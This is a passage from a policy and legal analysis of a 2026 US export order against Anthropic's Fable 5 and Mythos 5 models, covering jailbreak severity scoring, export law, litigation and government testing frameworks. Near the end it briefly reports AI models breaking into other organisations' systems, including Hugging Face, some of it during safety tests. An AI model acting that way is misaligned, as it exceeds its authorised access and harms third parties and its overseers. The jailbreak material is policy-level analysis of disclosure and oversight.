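- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide its threat reports before publication.
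- **Research.** Anthropic will create teams to work on priorities it shares with the government and set aside computing power for government testing.
- **Common standards.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

In this post, Anthropic neither agreed to wait for government permission before a release nor gave the government a contractual right to stop one. But Commerce had just shown how quickly it could act without such a right, and Lutnick could send another letter if he thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government's voluntary testing process.

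Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the offering. Investors would hesitate to buy shares in a company whose main products the government might switch off again.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

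Anthropic and the government had argued over whether the bypass was serious without an agreed definition of "serious". Anthropic therefore began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It proposed four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique works for.
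- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable's return. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

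Suppose a technique is widely shared online and works on the first attempt, but produces only what a free older model would. It would score high on ease and discoverability but low on capability gain. A technique that only a few experts could find, but that unlocked complete attacks on many kinds of system, would score low on the first two and high on capability gain. Based on Anthropic's comparison tests, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain. To dispute that score, the government would have had to explain what Fable had done that other models could not.

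A jailbreak's score can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Discoverability rises as soon as someone posts the technique online, and capability gain falls when competitors release equally capable models, even though a hospital's systems are no safer from attack. Developers also have an interest in giving their own models low scores, so a government would want someone else to check the scores.

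For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed the severity. It said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a channel for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic does not pay for reports, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

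In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system with similar criteria. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

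## Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled their dispute without asking a court whether the order of 12 June 2026 was legal. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law, because it treated the mere use of a model like a transfer of sensitive technology. If that reading of the law is right, the department can send a similar letter to any US company that lets foreigners use its models.

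Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal authorities in the letter and needed only one of them to be valid. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers items that might reach certain foreign military-intelligence services. Both apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so the order could restrict ordinary use of Claude only if answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

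### Interim controls on emerging technology

Section 4817 requires the president to set up a regular process in which several departments identify emerging and foundational technologies. According to the text on FindLaw, the departments must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must also include a public comment period.

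Subsection (b)(1) then requires the Secretary of Commerce to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary can do this by publishing regulations or through interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore had is-informed letters in mind. But the natural reading is that the Secretary can use them only for technology that the departments have already identified, as a stopgap until full regulations are ready.

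The words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" limit everything the Secretary may do under (b)(1), including interim controls. Congress made no exception for emergencies, although the government could make the sensible policy argument that an interim control is useless in an emergency if it has to wait for a comment period. Lawyers read the section in much the same way when it was new. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) described it as effectively requiring an interagency, "regular order" process to identify these technologies and add controls on them.

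In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on which emerging technologies it should identify, and its list of candidates included neural networks. Commerce might also argue that this list identified AI, but BIS had not yet decided which technologies to identify, and the category is broad enough to cover photo-sorting software.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the lack of an interagency review in testimony to Congress. According to S&P Global, he said that is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Kessler was talking about the usual licensing procedure, not the process for identifying technologies, so his testimony doesn't prove that the departments had never identified a category that included Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the models were three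 days old when Lutnick sent the letter, so the departments could hardly have considered them individually.

In an 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of the House had asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, on what basis it claimed the authority to bypass it. (The letter cited subsection (b) for the comment requirement, which is in subsection (a).) Unless Commerce can point to an earlier identification that covers these models, section 4817 does not support the order.

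The members also asked about section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA, a general power to tell a person that an export needs a licence. It has no identification requirement, so it would have been a safer basis for the letter. But neither Mayer Brown nor Harvard Law Review lists it among the authorities in Lutnick's letter, and courts usually judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time.

### The rule on military intelligence

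Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports", without an interagency process, if there is an unacceptable risk that they will serve certain foreign military-intelligence services. The regulation names agencies in ten countries, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A different section covers other government intelligence agencies. The regulation also defines end use narrowly, as work on weapons and other listed military items in support of one of the military-intelligence services.

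A bank in Toronto has no connection to the named agencies, so the government would have to rely on the risk of diversion. The rule applies to those agencies wherever they are, and the GRU could set up a front company in Canada and open an account. The government could cite Anthropic's own statement that operators linked to Alibaba ran almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is right, an intelligence service could presumably do the same, and a licence requirement for Russia and China alone would achieve little.

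This could justify a restriction that goes well beyond ten countries, but it is much harder to justify one that covers every foreign person. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. "Specific exports" is an odd description of every export to everyone, even if the letter did name two specific models. Just Security explains that Commerce has normally used is-informed letters to restrict sales to particular counterparties. The rule's presumption of denial makes sense for a company suspected of supplying the GRU, but for the bank it would mean refusing a customer whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

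The regulation does not define an "unacceptable" risk. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways a government could decide whether a risk is unacceptable. It could ask whether a model materially expands what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could treat a sensitive capability as sufficient reason on its own. In Anthropic's tests, other models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, which matters a great deal under the first approach but hardly at all under the second.

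Hoefer sees a serious case both for comparing a model with others before restricting it and for restricting it without that comparison. Nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government may not want to wait for proof that a model is new. But comparison makes more sense for an order that restricted one company, and by that test the government had a better case against Mythos 5 than against Fable 5.

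Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, makes the breadth of the first harder to defend. Axios reported that the department had by then evaluated the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards adequate for a list of organisations. It could therefore tell some safe customers from risky ones within two weeks. The first letter also had no end date. If it had been a short emergency measure, the government could fairly have argued that it needed those two weeks and that a complete ban was the only safe way to start.

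### What leaves the server

The EAR define an "item" as a physical good, software or technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States in any manner. A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone shares the technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing.

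Suppose a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a lease. The request goes to Anthropic's servers, which send back an answer. The weights and the software that runs them stay where they are. The answer leaves the country, but a list of problems with a lease is not controlled technology. It is therefore hard to identify anything in this exchange that Anthropic has exported, as the regulations define the term.

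Lutnick's letter required a licence for exports "of the Mythos or Fable models". If answering prompts does not export a model, Anthropic could in theory have obeyed the letter and kept serving Toronto. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quoted Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Testing this would have been reckless, because a person who wilfully violates ECRA faces up to 20 years in prison and officials had left no doubt about what they wanted.

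BIS had taken much the same view of cloud services for years. In October 2008 someone asked BIS whether the EAR applied to renting out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". It added that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Seventeen years later, Anthropic had to shut down two models because it could not determine its customers' nationalities.

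In January 2011, BIS issued a second opinion, on foreign network administrators who could see customers' controlled data. BIS reasoned that the cloud provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, so it did not make a deemed export by letting a foreign employee monitor that data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) described the opinion as another battle between BIS and cloud computing with no clear victor. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), no other main US export agency had issued formal guidance on the subject.

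The third opinion comes closest to the facts of a hosted model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns an online store whose customers used programs on the seller's server instead of downloading them. The bureau concluded that "there is no export of software" because a foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Someone who prompts Claude does the same. The bureau's conclusion applied even to foreign government users of certain encryption programs that they could not have downloaded without a licence.

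BIS wrote each of the three opinions for particular facts, and under the EAR nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations. BIS also cautioned in the 2014 opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context". But Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied widely on the opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. A private letter to one company would be an unusual way for BIS to announce a change in its position.

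Harvard Law Review also draws an argument from the 2016 rule that created the current definition of a release. BIS explained then that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. For example, an engineer whose badge opens a room full of blueprints has not received the blueprints until she looks at them. By this reasoning, using Fable does not release its weights, architecture or source code, because the user never sees them.

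The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. A software company in Chicago can give a program in this form to a Canadian employee in the same office without exporting anything. Emailing it to Toronto would be an export, because the exclusion doesn't apply across the border. For the customer in Toronto, it matters more that Anthropic sends no program in any form.

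### Arguments for treating access as an export

The government has a stronger case for treating particular answers as exports. If Mythos 5 wrote detailed instructions for building a cyberweapon and sent them to a user in Moscow, Anthropic would have transmitted technical information out of the country, just as if one of its engineers had emailed it. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers such outputs, and the 2014 opinion doesn't rule this out. Since 2022 the control list has included technology for developing "intrusion software", with exclusions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, so some of what Mythos can write is probably controlled technology.

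Lutnick did not rely on this in any detail. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify which controlled items the models would help anyone develop, produce or use. The EAR also doesn't cover published information, so it would not cover an answer that repeats a public vulnerability report. The definition of "technology" includes the word "models", but this is an unconvincing reason to call the whole model "technology", because the word has been there since at least 1996.

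To justify a ban on all answers, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards are too weak to keep controlled answers from foreigners. This argument is strongest for Mythos 5, which has no cyber safeguards for its approved users. For Fable 5, it depends on how serious Amazon's bypass was. By the same reasoning, BIS could make an aircraft company get a licence for all its foreign correspondence, because an engineer could attach a controlled blueprint to any email. BIS does not do this, but it penalises the company if somebody sends the blueprint.

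Distillation, which copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, gives the government a different argument. If export controls are meant to keep those abilities from an adversary, distillation can defeat them almost as thoroughly as stealing the weights. Harvard Law Review replies by comparing this to object code. A skilled programmer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet BIS does not treat handing over object code in the United States as a release of the source code. The comparison is good, though distillation may be easier and more damaging. A more practical objection is that distillation takes an enormous number of requests, and the customer with the lease made only one. A rule against distillation could limit the volume of requests, or apply to competing developers, without barring ordinary users.

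The government could also rely on the EAR's December 2024 provision on software keys. Under it, a company that needs a licence to export a program also needs one to export a key that lets someone use it. An API key lets a customer use Claude, so the provision might cover it if read literally. But the provision seems to have been written for customers who have a copy of the program, and a customer using Claude from Toronto does not have one. For example, it deals with keys that renew an existing licence and with restrictions that BIS imposes after the program has been exported.

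Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Pentagon case. That would help the government on factual questions, such as how likely Russia is to get hold of Mythos, but less on the meaning of "export". In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Judges may still defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation, but under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that reading has to reflect the agency's considered judgment. A private letter that contradicts three public opinions would probably not meet that requirement.

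The structure of ECRA also weakens the government's case. Under the U.S. Code, the president controls exports of items and, separately, Americans' activities related to specific dangers such as missiles, chemical weapons and foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), which introduced the military-intelligence controls, used both powers. The 2009 opinion made the same distinction. Under it, renting out computing power was not an export, but a company still needed a licence if it knew the service would directly help with certain missile or weapons work.

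Commerce could therefore stop Anthropic from knowingly helping the GRU without calling the help an export. But this power covers only services linked to one of the listed dangers, and serving the customer in Toronto has no such link. If every hosted service were already an export, Congress would have had much less reason to grant a separate, limited power over services.

### Three users under three readings

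The order could have had three different practical effects, depending on what Commerce was entitled to control. Three people illustrate the differences: a French engineer who works at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa, the Canadian customer in Toronto, and a US citizen who lives in Berlin.

| User | If only the weights are controlled | If dangerous outputs are controlled | If all access is controlled |
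|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer in San Francisco | Needs a licence to work with the weights, but not to send prompts | Needs a licence for answers that contain controlled technology | Needs a licence for any use |
| Canadian customer in Toronto | No licence | Needs a licence for such answers | Needs a licence for any use |
| US citizen in Berlin | No licence | Needs a licence for such answers | Needs a licence for any use |

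(Strictly, it is Anthropic that would have to get the licence in each case.)

Export law fits the weights best, because a company can hand them over. Even so, it is uncertain whether the engineer's access to them would be a deemed export. A deemed export has to involve technology or source code, and a court might decide that billions of numbers are more like object code. Commerce listed weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. Customers would not notice a control on the weights unless Anthropic wanted to run the model abroad. Copying the weights to a data centre in Canada would be an export, but the licence would cover the data centre and not each person who used it.

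Under both of the broader readings, the American in Berlin could lose the right to a controlled answer that she could receive in the United States. Under the EAR, sending technology to a US citizen inside the United States is not an export, and neither is passing it between Americans within one foreign country. Neither exemption covers an answer sent from a US server to Germany. The June letter that News Times quoted also covered her, because it applied to every destination abroad.

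In practice Commerce took the broadest view. Its letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, "including deemed exports", which suggests that Commerce thought the engineer had needed a licence. The reading limited to dangerous outputs fits the regulations best. It would have required Commerce to specify which answers it considered controlled, and Anthropic to block them for foreigners or for everyone. Fable's classifiers were already designed to do something similar.

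### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power over remote access by adding it to the activities that ECRA controls. According to BillTrack50's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the bill covers a foreign person who reaches a US-controlled item over a network from a different location, if this poses a serious national security risk.

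This bill would make it easier for Commerce to restrict the customer in Toronto, though Commerce would have to show a serious risk. The bill might also cover the French engineer if the servers were outside her office. It would not affect the American in Berlin, who is not a foreign person.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, because Congress would not otherwise need it. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an agency's existing power. One chamber's vote in 2026 is also weak evidence of what Congress meant when it enacted ECRA in 2018. The BIS opinions are better evidence because they come from the agency that now argues the opposite.

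The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists it as pending before the Senate Banking Committee. A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), went to the same committee in December 2025 with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

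### What a court could review

A company can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to have a federal order set aside on the grounds that the agency gave no adequate reasons, ignored evidence or skipped a required comment period. Lutnick's letter looks vulnerable on all three grounds. But section 4821 of ECRA exempts the department's export control work from the relevant parts of the APA, so a challenger needs a different kind of claim.

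A challenger could argue that the department went beyond its statutory authority. The D.C. Circuit considered such a claim in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), in which a textile company in Xinjiang challenged its place on an export blacklist. The court agreed that it could hear the claim, but said that only a violation of a clear and mandatory statutory command would be enough, and it refused to suspend the listing. The Supreme Court set a similarly high standard in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), requiring challengers to show that an agency had violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Under this standard, a judge could think that Commerce had misread "export" and still rule in its favour.

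Section 4817 contains a specific prohibition that may be a challenger's best argument. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, bars the president from using it to restrict exports of "informational materials" such as publications, films and artworks, in any format. Harvard Law Review treats this exemption as a limit on sanctions with no equivalent in the EAR. That is true of the EAR in general, but section 4817(b)(4) forbids the Secretary to use subsection (b) to control any technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the exemption. Because Lutnick cited section 4817, a challenger can invoke the exemption.

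It is unclear whether the exemption covers Claude's answers. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok, partly because users share informational materials through the app. Claude's answers are text, so they have a decent claim to the same treatment. However, the Treasury applies the exemption only to materials that already exist, and Claude writes each answer after the customer asks for it. The exemption also has exceptions for some security controls. Even if it did cover Claude's answers, Lutnick would lose only one of his two authorities, because the exemption does not apply to the rule on military intelligence.

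IEEPA would not have been an easy alternative for the government. It covers some things that the EAR does not, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict "cloud-based services" to Russia. But IEEPA's exemption for informational materials applies directly, and Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury has no real equivalent of an is-informed letter.

A challenger could also bring constitutional claims. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president made it sell wind farms near a naval site. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence, and it had 90 minutes to comply. The government would reply that an urgent threat justified acting first. Users might argue that the First Amendment protects their right to receive information, but the government would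 answer that it was restricting what the models could do, not any idea they expressed. The American in Berlin could bring such a claim, but the Canadian in Toronto probably could not, because foreigners abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Only one customer is known to have taken the June order to court. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Fable 5 to develop it. Legion is American, but its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case.

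Legion said that it had lost the central tool of its development work "instantaneously" and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion still had every older Claude model and could have bought a competitor's, so "existential" is hard to take at face value. But a start-up that loses its best engineering tool for an unknown period has a real grievance, and courts can hear customers as well as exporters. Writing about a different export dispute, Lawfare similarly suggested that customers whose chip orders became slower or more expensive could have standing to sue.

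Legion's complaint alleged that the order went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act allow, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its outputs were informational materials. It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case.

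ECRA's exemption would have been an immediate obstacle to Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion could have replied that the exemption protects only actions that ECRA authorises, but it would then have had to prove that the order was unauthorised, which was already the hard part of its case. Its contract claim was not strong either, because a right to buy a service from Anthropic does not usually include a right to have that service free from government interference.

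No judge ruled on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case in July. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". The firm titled its analysis of Lutnick's final letter *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

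Legion might have tried to continue the case. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and to end again before a court can rule. The order lasted 18 days, while a federal case can easily take a year. But Legion would have had to show that it was likely to face the same kind of order again, and it would have been paying lawyers to argue about a restriction that no longer affected it.

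The same thing could happen after the next order. A customer's reason to sue mostly disappears once the model is back online, so the government can end the case by restoring access. The developer has the most at stake and the best claim to an explanation, but it needs the government's cooperation for future releases. Anthropic, for example, negotiated over the export order and never sued.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. Every developer would then at least know which models were covered. The control would not settle whether a foreign customer's prompt causes an export, which still requires a court ruling or a Senate vote.

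## Government testing and staged releases by agreement

No court has decided whether the June export order was legal, but the government does not need legal authority to make voluntary requests of developers. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released a new family of models to only a small group of customers at the White House's request. No statute required this, and OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. US officials have made similar arrangements with developers on testing before release and, since September 2026, on companies' internal safety controls.

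### Testing agreements with CAISI

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US government's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies then renegotiated their agreements to match CAISI's new instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

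A developer that signs a testing agreement can still release its model to whomever it likes, so the agreement does not restrict access. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports. When Congress asked about the analysis behind the June order, Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export control chief, pointed to CAISI. A developer that volunteers a model for testing may therefore be giving the government evidence for imposing a restriction.

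In late June the White House was pressing Meta to sign an agreement too, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order.

### The executive order of 2 June

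In the spring, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for the order. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. The final version allows 30 days, which the law firm A&O Shearman considers the most significant change.

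President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It told several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

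The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, because the tests are classified. The order therefore directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.

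The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although some news reports describe them as 30 days before public release. If a developer wanted its partners to have a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public would have to wait until the partner stage ended, and the order sets no limit on how long that stage may last. The order also encourages access during the partner stage, as it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

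Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it only stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, the power to require export licences, against Anthropic ten days later. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce section 3(c), because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

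### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the most capable model, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had not planned to restrict access, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Then two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners.

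Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the administration's request to OpenAI as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had reportedly approved a list of organisations that could use Anthropic's Mythos, but Anthropic had already decided not to release that model to the public.

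A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* summarised a report by The Information that the government also wanted a staggered release to give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

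OpenAI's own tests give some support to the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI judged that it fell short of "Critical", a danger threshold in its safety framework. The restriction also covered Terra and Luna, and OpenAI reported strong gains in cyber skills for both.

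The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI's statement that the partners' "participation has been shared with the government" does not mention this requirement. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback. An official's objection could apparently keep out a customer OpenAI was willing to serve. The government had published no criteria for these decisions and offered no appeal.

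OpenAI said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and because the government was still working on a regular process for future releases. It also argued for a phased release on safety grounds, because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. But it objected to the arrangement as a "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees much the same in a memo.

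CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

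The official was right about the law. But two days before the preview, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The decision was therefore probably not OpenAI's alone.

The request disrupted customers much less than the order against Anthropic did. They had to wait about two weeks for something new, while users of Fable 5 lost a tool they had already built into their work. Limiting access to a short list of organisations also avoided the nationality checks that Anthropic had been unable to do. But the government had to explain even less than it did for the order. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent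 rules.

### The August framework

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

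The White House has not named the participants. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether the text was final. The companies may therefore have agreed only in principle.

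The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The fullest account comes from people whom companies or officials had briefed on the meetings. They gave Axios' *Scoop* (2026) these details:

- **Covered models.** The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither of these conditions clearly.
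- **Open models.** It excludes models whose weights the developer publishes, and does not restrict them after release.
- **Review.** Officials from several offices examine a model for up to 30 days. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible.
- **Security.** During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

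The limits on employees could be the framework's strictest access restriction, because they would apply to the developer's own staff. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Nolan reported that an unreleased model was partly responsible. Vetting customers can't prevent harm that a model causes before it is released to them, which is a good reason to limit employees' access. But engineers need to use a model to fix the problems reviewers find, so overly tight limits could slow safety work.

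Testing a nearly finished model has a similar drawback. The results are more useful than those from an early version because officials see roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards. But if officials find a serious flaw a week before launch, the developer has little time to fix it and a strong commercial reason to play it down.

Excluding open models is harder to justify as a security measure. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a review before release would matter more for an open model than for a hosted one. The exclusion also covers open Chinese models that are close to the American ones in capability, although a voluntary US framework would probably not have reached those anyway. Nolan reported that some also argue the exclusion could hurt companies that make open models, because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

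Secrecy makes this worse for smaller companies. Semafor pointed out that a company outside the briefings would have trouble deciding whether to opt in. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that by September a coalition of left and right groups was asking the White House to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not know who the trusted partners were or why the government had chosen them.

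The government has a reasonable case for keeping the cyber tests classified. If it published them, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn which capabilities worry the NSA most. This case does not extend to the procedure, because officials could say who makes the decisions and how a rejected partner can object without revealing test questions.

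Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards that everyone has to meet, because a company that stays out while its competitors take part can face informal pressure. Kessler made some of that pressure explicit in July, when he told Congress that his bureau could act if developers did not cooperate.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the voluntary commitments of 2023, did not sign it. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general, but did not change the legal definition of AI, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

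*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. None of the promises that news reports describe limits who may use a model. That makes sense, because better vetting of customers would not have prevented the summer's incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Meta's and Anthropic's had done so during safety tests.

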